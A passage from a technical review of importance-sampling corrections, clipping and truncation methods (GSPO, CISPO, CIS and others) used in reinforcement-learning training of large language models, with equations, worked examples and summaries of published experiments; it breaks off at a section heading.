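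Sequence weights solve this problem, but GSPO's ratio barely helps. Suppose two responses have sequence weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The opening receives a net push of 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both responses have 10,000 tokens, GSPO's ratios are 1.00004 and 0.99993, and the net push is 0.00005 before division by length.

The practical argument for GSPO comes from mixture-of-experts models. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the sub-networks that process a given response change after each update, which makes token ratios fluctuate widely. The Qwen team previously used Routing Replay, which records the old policy's choice of sub-networks and reuses it when computing the ratios. This takes extra memory and communication. GSPO avoids the problem by averaging across tokens. In a 10,000-token response, a single token with a ratio of 50 raises $s$ from 1 to only 1.0004.

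The team also suggests that GSPO could use the sampling engine's probabilities directly, because an average over a response should tolerate small numerical differences. But this works only if those differences largely cancel. If engine mismatch lowers the log ratio by an average of 0.0005 per token, $s$ is 0.9995 before any update, which is below the lower bound the team used.

Zheng and colleagues, from the same team, later returned to token-level weights, using their first-order approximation as justification. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, token-level training on reused batches was stable when they combined clipping with a suitable form of Routing Replay. GSPO is therefore not the only way to stabilize such models.

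### Training results and clip fractions

The GSPO experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and split each batch into four parts for successive updates. The clipping range was 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge normally, but GSPO trained stably without it. With the same compute and number of prompts, GSPO had higher training accuracy than GRPO and better results on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, which test mathematics and programming.

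GSPO learns faster than GRPO despite a clip fraction about a hundred times higher, which the Qwen team takes as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But the two clip fractions measure different things. In the log-normal example, almost no token ratios leave GRPO's range. For a 10,000-token response, the standard deviation of $\log s$ is 0.0003, about the distance from 1 to GSPO's lower bound. Ordinary variation therefore puts many responses outside GSPO's range, and clipping a response removes the gradients of all its tokens. However, the team reported that adjusting the ranges left a gap of the same order of magnitude between the clip fractions, so the chosen widths may not explain all of the gap.

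### Why the ratio is not an importance weight

Unlike a true importance weight, GSPO's ratio does not average one under the behavior policy, and it does not convert an average over that policy's responses into an average over the current policy's. For responses of a fixed length $T>1$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^{1/T}\big]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\big)^{1/T}=1,$$

with equality only if all the weights are equal.

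The earlier two-response example shows both failures. The behavior policy gives the rewarded response a 20% chance, and its weight is 2.5, while the other response has a weight of 0.625. If each response has two tokens, GSPO's ratios are the square roots of these weights, 1.58 and 0.79, which average 0.95 under the behavior policy. The estimated reward is 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.32 instead of the correct 0.5, and dividing by the average ratio raises it only to 0.33. With 10,000 tokens per response, the estimate is 0.20002, almost exactly the behavior policy's reward of 0.2.

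Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, derive the general rule. Weighting by $w^{1/T}$ gives averages under a distribution proportional to

$$\mu(y)^{1-1/T}\,\pi_\theta(y)^{1/T},$$

which approaches the behavior policy as $T$ grows. The ratio also treats responses with very different weights as equal. If the average log ratio is 0.0003 per token, $s$ is 1.0003 at any length, but the true weight is 1.35 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for 10,000.

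*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes GSPO's ratio as a biased correction that reduces variance. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends the geometric mean for shorter segments of reasoning, showing that its error is bounded when updates are small. For a 100-token segment with an average log ratio of 0.0003, the exact ratio is 1.03 and the geometric mean is 1.0003, an error of 3%. For a full response of 10,000 tokens with the same average, the exact ratio is about 20 and the geometric mean is still 1.0003, so the same argument would have to justify a much larger error.

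### Effective sample size and drift per token

An ESS computed from GSPO's ratios stays close to the batch size regardless of the true weights. In the log-normal example with a very large batch, the ESS fraction is $e^{-0.0009T}$ for the sequence weights and $e^{-0.0009/T}$ for GSPO's ratios, so the first falls and the second rises as responses get longer.

| Tokens | Sequence weights within GSPO's range | ESS fraction of sequence weights | ESS fraction of GSPO's ratios |
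|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 to 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 to 1.49 | 0.41 | 0.999999 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 to 55 | 0.00012 | 0.9999999 |

GSPO multiplies gradients by nearly equal ratios, so the ratios add almost no variance. A high effective sample size (ESS) correctly reflects this, but it does not show whether the responses represent the current policy.

The ratio is more informative about drift. The average of $-\log s$ is the approximate KL from the previous section with every response counted equally, and a single long response gives a fairly precise estimate of it. In the example, $\log s$ has a mean of −0.00045 at every length, and its standard deviation falls from 0.003 at 100 tokens to 0.0003 at 10,000. $s$ is therefore reasonable for limiting the size of an update, although large changes in opposite directions can cancel. If half the tokens in a response have a ratio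 of 1.5 and the other half 1/1.5, $s$ is exactly 1.

### Training with and without the weights

If GSPO mainly limits drift, removing $s$ from the gradient while keeping the clipping should change little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen et al., 2025) made this comparison for both GRPO-style and GSPO-style training. The unweighted versions still used the ratio to decide which gradients to delete, but gave every remaining gradient a weight of 1.

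The GRPO-style test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. In one setting, the responses were between 8 and 23 updates old. The weighted and unweighted versions performed almost identically, while plain policy-gradient training without clipping or weights collapsed. Widening the unweighted version's range to 0.4–3 sped up learning without destabilizing it, except when all the training data came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate did not produce the same improvement.

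The GSPO-style test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger set of mathematics problems and a range of 0.9994 to 1.0008. The sampler received new parameters after every eight updates. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. Yao and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

Together, these experiments support the view that clipping acts as regularization, stabilizing training by limiting how far the policy moves, and that the importance weights contribute little. However, the GSPO result is weak evidence about importance sampling, because the weights removed in that experiment were already almost 1. A response with a positive advantage keeps its gradient only if $s$ is at most 1.0008. For negative advantages, $s$ has no upper bound. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) criticizes this gap in both GRPO and GSPO. The missing bound matters less for GSPO, because even $s = 1.01$ on a 10,000-token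 response would require a sequence weight above $10^{43}$.

Neither test used exact sequence weights, so neither shows what a full correction would have achieved. Yao and colleagues give an example in which unweighted training fails. Three possible actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behavior policy chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, so training pushes toward the second action with strength 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132 and toward the third with only 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.042. If the data keep coming from this behavior policy, training converges to the second-best action because the best one is too rare in the data.

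Weights that correct for engine mismatch can also be essential. Zheng and colleagues trained on fresh responses, with a sampler that used 8-bit numbers and a trainer that used 16-bit numbers. Training quickly collapsed when they removed the token weights that corrected for this difference. Yao and colleagues' tests concerned policy drift, so their results do not justify dropping the correction for engine mismatch.

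### Clip rates that depend on length

GSPO's authors normalize by length partly so that one clipping range can suit all responses. Mao and colleagues show that it does not. If the log weight of a response with $L$ tokens is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt L$ and mean near zero, the probability that $|\log s|$ exceeds a bound $\xi$ is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\xi\sqrt L}{\sigma}\right),$$

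where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability falls with length, because averaging over more tokens brings $s$ closer to 1. A fixed range for the full sequence weight has the opposite effect.

Their remedy, Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO), clips the log weight at a bound proportional to $\sqrt L$. From 217,454 responses, they estimated $\sigma$ at 0.0304, almost the same as in the log-normal example. With this value and the upper bounds from their experiments, the formulas give the following shares of responses outside the range on either side:

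| Clipping rule | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO, $s$ up to 1.0004 | 68% | 19% |
| Sequence weight up to 1.667 | 60% | 87% |
| FSPO, log weight up to $0.03\sqrt L$ | 32% | 32% |

Actual clip fractions are lower because only one bound applies, depending on the sign of the advantage, but the measured rates followed the same pattern. GSPO therefore learns from a larger share of long responses than of short ones. Mao and colleagues summarize the imbalance as half the average relative deviation of the acceptance rate from its mean. This measure was 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for the fixed range on sequence weights and 0.037 for FSPO.

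They also prove that a small imbalance keeps the clipped gradient close in direction to the true gradient. Under the most favorable assumptions, the cosine similarity between the two is guaranteed to be at least 0.86 when the imbalance is 0.037, but only at least 0.31 when it is 0.264. The proof assumes that unclipped responses keep their exact sequence weights, so it does not strictly cover GSPO.

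The assumed mean near zero is also a problem because true weights must average one. Normal log weights with this spread need a mean of about −4.6 at 10,000 tokens, and a mean of zero would make the average weight about 100. With the correct mean, the share of responses below GSPO's lower bound would rise from 57% at 1,000 tokens to 70% at 10,000. Mao and colleagues instead observed a falling clip rate, which suggests that the recorded ratios were not true importance weights, or that the log ratios had a much thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. One possible reason the ratios were not true weights is that the sampling engine generated the responses while the training engine supplied both probabilities.

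On Qwen3-8B-Base, FSPO's final average over three mathematics tests was 49.0%, compared with 46.8% for GSPO and 47.1% for GRPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, FSPO reached 29.2% and GSPO 28.2%. The experiments used a single random seed, so these differences could be noise, especially the smaller one. FSPO makes clipping more even across lengths, but a few responses can still dominate an update. It allows a weight of up to 20 on a 10,000-token response with a positive advantage. If the other 31 responses in a batch of 32 each have a weight of 1, that response accounts for 39% of the total weight.

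### A smooth alternative without length normalization

VESPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, also starts from the full sequence weight but replaces clipping with a smooth function. They look for a distribution $Q$ that stays close to the behavior policy while favoring responses that the current policy makes more probable:

$$\min_Q\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_Q[w]\le C.$$

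The constraint on the average weight limits variance. The solution is proportional to $\mu\,w^\alpha e^{-\lambda w}$, where $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. Rescaling it so that on-policy responses have a weight of 1 gives

$$\phi(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}.$$

Shen and colleagues choose $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$ for positive advantages, and $c_1=3$ and $c_2=2$ for negative ones. The new weight never exceeds 1.24, so no response can dominate through its weight alone. But responses with very small or very large true weights contribute almost nothing. For a positive advantage, a true weight of 2 becomes 0.2, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.04, and a weight of 20 becomes practically zero. In the log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, the median weight of 0.011 becomes 0.002, so most of the batch would have almost no effect under VESPO. Chen and colleagues criticize VESPO because good responses that the policy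 has become less likely to produce receive almost no gradient.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, splitting each batch into 4 to 64 parts for successive updates. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Updates per batch | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 47.6% | 61.8% |

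When length normalization was added to VESPO, dividing the log weight by the number of tokens led to collapse around step 350, and dividing by the square root of that number caused repeated gradient spikes. A normalized weight is nearly always close to 1, where $\phi$ is also close to 1, so the change effectively turned VESPO into unweighted training without clipping. GSPO keeps its clipping, so these results do not show that normalization harms GSPO.

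Chen and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for VESPO on the same base model. With 8 updates per batch, GSPO averaged 49.7% over six mathematics tests and VESPO averaged 49.2%. With 32 updates, GSPO averaged 46.2% and VESPO 49.3%, with standard errors of about 1.8 points. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, VESPO led by 3 to 6 points. Chen and colleagues limited the larger model's responses to 8,192 tokens, penalized length beyond 4,096 and evaluated the final checkpoint. Shen and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens and chose the best checkpoint for each method. Any of these differences could have reduced VESPO's lead.

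## CISPO and other fixed caps on the weights

Truncation keeps every sample and limits only its weight, unlike the clipping in PPO and GSPO. Since 2025, several developers have trained large language models this way, usually by applying a constant cap to each token's ratio. Some use the cap to handle policy drift, and others to handle engine mismatch.

### Rare reasoning tokens

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes the problem that led to CISPO. In early experiments, GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and MiniMax traced this to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the model gave them low probabilities before reinforcement learning. The first of the 16 updates on each batch often pushed their ratios above the clipping range, after which clipping could remove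 their contribution to the other 15.

Qi and colleagues also criticize PPO for this bias against rare tokens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping bound to reduce the bias, but MiniMax found that less effective in its own setup.

### The CISPO objective

MiniMax's alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the weight instead of deleting the gradient:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right],\qquad \hat r_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}).$$

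The function sg, short for stop-gradient, tells the code to treat the weight as a constant during differentiation. MiniMax set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ so high that the lower bound had no effect. With the cap $\tau=1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, each token then contributes the gradient

$$\min(r_{i,t},\tau)\,A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

apart from the division by the total number of tokens. This is Ionides's truncated importance sampling, applied to each token separately.

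The stop-gradient keeps rare tokens in the gradient. If the code differentiated $\min(r,\tau)A$ directly, the gradient would be $rA\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ below the cap and zero above it, where the expression is constant. CISPO instead differentiates the log-probability, so the gradient remains when the weight reaches the cap. With a cap of 2, "Wait" has a weight of 1.3 when its ratio is 1.3, and a weight of 2 when its ratio is 5.

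*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later family of models that write code and use tools, also trained with CISPO. Its formula limits the ratio to between 0 and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Ratios are never negative, so the lower limit has no effect and the weight is the same as in M1. The advantage differs from M1's because it sums the rewards from the current step onward, so it can vary within a trajectory. The M2 models show that a capped token weight can work in a large production system, but they don't show how much of their performance comes from the cap.

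### Training comparisons

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's mathematics data. CISPO scored higher than both on AIME 2024 after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. The comparison covers only one model and one test of 30 problems.

MiniMax also had to adjust the cap later. When it raised M1's length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of long responses turned into garbled text. Responses with negative advantages had grown longer much faster than those with positive ones, so large negative gradients built up near the end. MiniMax lowered the cap and the limit on the gradient norm, changed how it averaged the loss, and stopped repetitive responses early. It made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the lower cap helped.

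A much larger comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its success rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of compute, $R_0$ the initial success rate and $R_\infty$ the estimated ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $C^{-B}$.

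In the first comparison, CISPO and GSPO both had a substantially higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Khatri and colleagues then combined their best choices into one recipe and changed only the loss, from CISPO to DAPO. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the two ceilings were within the 0.02 margin of error. The exponent $B$ was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO, so doubling the compute near the ceiling would divide the remaining gap by about 4.0 with CISPO and 3.4 with DAPO. Khatri and colleagues say the margin of error for $B$ is hard to estimate.

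DAPO's lower ceiling in the first comparison may be partly due to engine mismatch. The combined recipe computes the network's last layer in 32-bit precision, which brings the two engines' probabilities closer. In the earlier setup, this change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

CISPO's clearest advantage in this study is that it needs less tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave no significant differences, while changing DAPO's upper bound changed the performance ceiling. GSPO was robust to small changes in its range, but the published range was about ten times too narrow for this model, and several runs diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model. CISPO's cap may have mattered little because few ratios reached it. The sampler was at most eight updates behind, and only tokens with a behavior-policy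 probability below 0.25 can exceed a ratio of 4.

CISPO did worse in a long theorem-proving experiment. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 3,323 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They chose CISPO to represent methods with group-based advantages because of Khatri and colleagues' results. CISPO solved the fewest problems of the three methods they compared, because its proofs lost variety. The other two methods concentrated on problems the model had seldom solved, so they differed from CISPO in more than the weights, and the result does not show that the cap caused the loss of variety.

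### What a fixed cap leaves out

Like GRPO's token ratios, CISPO's weights do not account for how likely the current policy was to write the preceding text. The resulting error exists even when no ratio reaches the cap, so raising the cap would not remove it.

Unlike Ionides's cap, which grows with the square root of the sample size, this cap also stays fixed, so its bias does not average out over a long run.

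This bias falls on the tokens whose probability has risen most. With a cap of 5, it affects only tokens with a behavior-policy probability below 0.2, which include the rare tokens that CISPO was meant to protect. They keep a smaller gradient than importance sampling would give them. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.3, its ratio is 30, and a cap of 5 reduces its gradient to a sixth. The reduction matters most when the advantage is negative and training should make the token less likely.

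CISPO also lacks PPO's limit on how far a batch can move the policy. Suppose the probability of a token in a bad response has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. PPO removes the token's gradient, but CISPO keeps pushing the probability down with a weight of 1/3. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues on PPO's trust region, such gradients were enough to cause collapse, and truncating the weights at 3 did not prevent it. MiniMax trained successfully with 16 updates per batch, so collapse is avoidable, but the learning rate and other settings then have to keep the steps small.

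### Truncation against engine mismatch

Yao, Liu and colleagues, who reported the disagreement between vLLM and FSDP in 2025, proposed truncation as the remedy. Their method keeps PPO's objective and multiplies each token's term by a capped engine ratio:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)},\,C\right)\cdot\min\big(\rho_tA,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

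As before, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability at the sampler's parameters. For the word "will" in the first section's example, the engine ratio is 1.05 and $\rho_t$ is 1.43. Truncation applies to the engine ratio, and PPO's clipping applies to $\rho_t$. Lambert calls the two corrections complementary.

A cap of 2 is common, and Li and colleagues tested it against both sources of mismatch in their 40-step Countdown runs. They applied it to the full token ratio, without PPO's clipping. The table gives the KL divergence from on-policy training and the share of test problems solved. The KL figures are multiples of the divergence between two independent on-policy runs.

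| Sampler | Correction | KL divergence | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit parameters | None | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| 8-bit parameters | Cap of 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% |
| 8-bit parameters | Cap of 2 and centering | 1.11 | 46.0% |
| Stale | None | 345 | 0.2% |
| Stale | Cap of 2 | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Stale | Cap of 2 and centering | 2.1 | 32.0% |

On-policy training solved 46.5%. The cap therefore corrected almost all of the damage from reduced precision but less than half of that from staleness. Li and colleagues explain that staleness compounds because any bias left after the correction enters the next update, which moves the policy further from the sampler.

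Centering addresses an error caused by capping the weights. When the current policy samples the next token, the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero, so a constant advantage has no effect on average. This average is generally nonzero for tokens sampled from another policy. Weighting by the exact token ratios brings it back to zero, but capped ratios correct it only partly. Centering removes the remaining error by subtracting the average weighted gradient under the sampling policy at each position.

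*AIS* (2026), a paper on training with reduced-precision samplers, objects to using the same correction strength for every batch. The P3O algorithm instead sets its cap from the batch's effective sample size.

### Sequence-level caps and masking

Liu, Li and colleagues, who reported the collapsing GRPO runs, apply the cap to the sequence weight instead. One version truncates the weight to the cap, and the other masks (drops) any response whose weight exceeds it.

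On long responses, a low cap removes most of the correction. In the log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, only about 4% of responses have a weight above 2, but these account for 90% of the total weight. Truncating weights at 2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.19, and masking those above 2 lowers it to 0.10. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics competitions, avoids this dependence on length by basing the mask on the geometric mean of the token ratios, as in GSPO.

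IcePop, a method from the developers of the Ling models, masks individual tokens. It uses the exact ratio as the token's weight if the ratio falls inside a fixed interval, and sets the weight to zero otherwise. With an interval from 0.5 to 5, for example, a token with a ratio of 4 gets a weight of 4, and a token with a ratio of 6 gets a weight of zero. If a faulty probability caused the high ratio, masking removes the token's contribution, while truncation still gives it the largest permitted weight. If the ratio is correct, masking loses more information than truncation.

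DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from late 2025, used a mask that drops a response only if its advantage is negative and the current policy has become much less likely to produce it, as measured by the average log ratio per token. The mask targets the same kind of gradient that destabilized Qi and colleagues' training runs.

### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap treats the same engine error differently depending on the token's probability. Their identity from earlier, $r-1=(1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, relates the engine ratio $r$ to the training engine's probability $p$ and the difference in log-odds $\varepsilon$. Since the typical size of $\varepsilon$ barely depends on $p$, they cap $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$ for every token. Substituting this limit into the identity gives calibrated importance sampling (CIS):

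$$r_{\text{CIS}}=\min\big(r,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big).$$

With its default of $\lambda=2.3$, CIS allows the odds of a token to differ by a factor of at most 3.3. The table compares this limit with a fixed cap of 2.

| Probability $p$ | CIS cap on the ratio | Odds factor allowed by CIS | Odds factor allowed by a fixed cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 3.3 | 11 |
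| 0.99 | 1.02 | 3.3 | 101 |

For tokens whose probability $p$ is close to 1, the CIS cap would be so close to 1 that it would clip weights that differ from 1 only by rounding error. The code therefore sets a minimum of 0.005 for $1-p$.

The proof follows the usual argument for truncation. Suppose that no token's gradient is longer than $b$ and that the $n$ tokens are independent. The weight removed from a token is $(1-p)(e^\varepsilon-1-\lambda)_+$, so the length of the bias is at most $b$ times its average. The variance is at most $b^2/n$ times the average squared weight. Adding the squared bias and the variance gives

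$$\text{mean squared error}\le b^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)(e^\varepsilon-1-\lambda)_+\big]\Big)^2+\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{CIS}}^2\big].$$

Since $r_{\text{CIS}}$ never exceeds $1+\lambda$, the last expectation is at most 10.9 for $\lambda=2.3$, however heavy the tail of $\varepsilon$. The error is measured against the token-level gradient, which already omits the weight of the preceding text. Yu and colleagues concede that any finite cap has a similar bound.

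Their case for CIS therefore depends on which tokens the bias affects. For tokens with a probability below 0.3, CIS removed less than half as much weight as a fixed cap of 2. Its overall gradient bias, measured at 6,000 token positions, was 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for the fixed cap.

The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests for three mixture-of-experts models trained on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with three repetitions per method.

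| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Capped sequence weight | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Masked sequence weight | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average on all three models. It led IcePop by 0.4 to 0.9 points, but the two methods had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the consistent ranking is more convincing than any single difference. Grade-school problems need fairly short solutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about responses of 10,000 tokens.

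In tests on the smallest model, two badly placed limits reduced average accuracy far below the 28.9% measured before training. A fixed cap of 1.13 reduced it to 8.9%, although the cap affected about as many tokens as CIS (4.3% compared with 3.8%). Adding a lower limit to CIS, which raised the smallest weights to at least one half, reduced it to 6.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that only the upper tail needs a limit, since small ratios add almost no variance. This does not fully explain the collapse, because the uncorrected run set every small weight to 1 and still reached 31.0%.

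### A reference without engine mismatch

Accuracy alone does not show how much of the mismatch a correction has removed. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. It uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A run with VeXact shows how training would go without engine mismatch.

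The first experiments used one update per batch, without clipping or importance weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run with vLLM began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since only the sampling engine differed, this is strong evidence that engine mismatch alone can cause a run to degrade.

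With GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward near 0.93. With vLLM, when the ratio's denominator came from the trainer, the reward fell to about 0.4, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. When the denominator came from the sampler, as it should, the reward still fell to about 0.4. One proposed reason is that the optimizer improves the trainer's version of the model, and some of these changes do not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. Importance weights can't correct this, because they change only how much each sample counts.

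The study then tested whether existing corrections could make a vLLM run behave like VeXact. The best combination capped each token's engine ratio $r$ at 2 and dropped whole responses with too much mismatch. The mismatch was the sum over tokens of either $-\log r$ or $r-1-\log r$, and the choice made little difference. With both rules, the reward curve stayed close to VeXact's. Dropping responses without the token cap worked less well, and worse still when the rule used the ratio of the current policy to the sampler, which also includes the ordinary policy change that PPO already limits.

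The threshold for dropping a response was 0.001. The code probably applies it to an average over tokens, because a sum would make it extremely strict, and a 1,000-token response would pass the second rule only if its log ratios were typically below about 0.0014. The comparison of corrections used one small model and mathematics problems. The thresholds came from earlier work, and without a reference such as VeXact, there is no direct way to check whether they suit another model.

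### Corrections that only delayed collapse

Correcting engine mismatch with weights failed more often in *Beyond Precision*, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch so that this mismatch was the only source of uneven weights. The uncorrected run collapsed at about step 300. Most truncation and masking methods extended the stable period, but their runs then collapsed more completely than the uncorrected one. Of the methods tested, including masking token ratios above 2, only truncating token ratios at 2 prevented the collapse.

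Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, which suggests that the size of the updates affects it. The paper supports this with a standard approximation. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the expected improvement from a step is proportional to $\eta$, while the harm from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Lowering the rate therefore reduces the harm by a larger factor than the improvement. It does not remove the direct effect of a biased gradient, which is also proportional to $\eta$.

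A permanently low learning rate slows early training, so the proposed schedule starts at the normal rate and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The paper sets the interval at 1.8 times the step at which response length surges. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but an interval of 250 steps only delayed the collapse. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The rule is based on these two models, so it may not hold for others.

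The schedule also stabilized the run with masking. Adding it to truncation raised accuracy further and reduced the spikes in mismatch. The two methods can therefore be combined, since the cap limits the influence of individual tokens and the lower learning rate limits the growth of the mismatch.

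## Training experiments that track effective sample size

Several methods compute the effective sample size (ESS) or a related statistic for each batch and adjust training accordingly. A fixed learning-rate schedule, by contrast, works only if engineers know in advance when the importance weights will become unreliable. Experiments with these methods provide the best available evidence on whether a falling ESS predicts collapse, and some evidence on whether uneven weights cause it.

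### Early methods for games and control

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, introduced POIS, an algorithm that takes many updates on one batch before collecting another. Simply maximizing the weighted average reward would fail, because the policy could put nearly all its probability on whichever sample happened to score best. POIS therefore maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. If no reward is larger than $B$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

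$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_i w_iR_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}},\qquad \mathrm{ESS}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}.$$

For $B=1$ and $\delta=0.4$, the penalty is 0.15 at an ESS of 64 and 0.41 at an ESS of 9. The guarantee strictly holds only for a policy chosen independently of the batch. POIS uses the batch to choose its policy, so the penalty is only a heuristic there.

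On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the best setting of $\delta$ was 0.4. A $\delta$ of 0.2 kept the ESS high but made learning too cautious to reach the best policy. With $\delta$ close to 1, the ESS fell, the variance of the weights rose, and the results were also worse.

In *P3O*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019) capped the ratios of replayed actions at the ESS fraction, and used one minus that fraction to set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the behavior policy. They wanted to avoid choosing a cap by hand, which they had found hard. When they ran ACER on Atari games with its published cap of 10, the term meant to add back what truncation removes stayed at zero throughout training, so practically no ratio can have exceeded the cap.

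### ESS before a collapse

Huang and colleagues monitored ESS during asynchronous training of language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with responses up to 10 updates old. Each batch had 512 responses of at most 2,048 tokens. The update weighted every response by its sequence weight, truncated at 8, and had no KL penalty.

The ESS fraction of the sequence weights first declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler and the current policy rose sharply only after this collapse, while the training reward and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell sharply. The same sequence of events occurred in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school problems with responses up to 12 updates old. Stable runs kept a healthy ESS.

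These are example runs, and Huang and colleagues did not count how often a low ESS was a false alarm. They also did not propose an alarm threshold, and the normal ESS varies between tasks. Their on-policy reference value for the ESS fraction was 1.0 on MATH but 0.55 on a tool-use task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm would go off on the tool-use task after a slight decline.

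### Variance Controlled Policy Optimization

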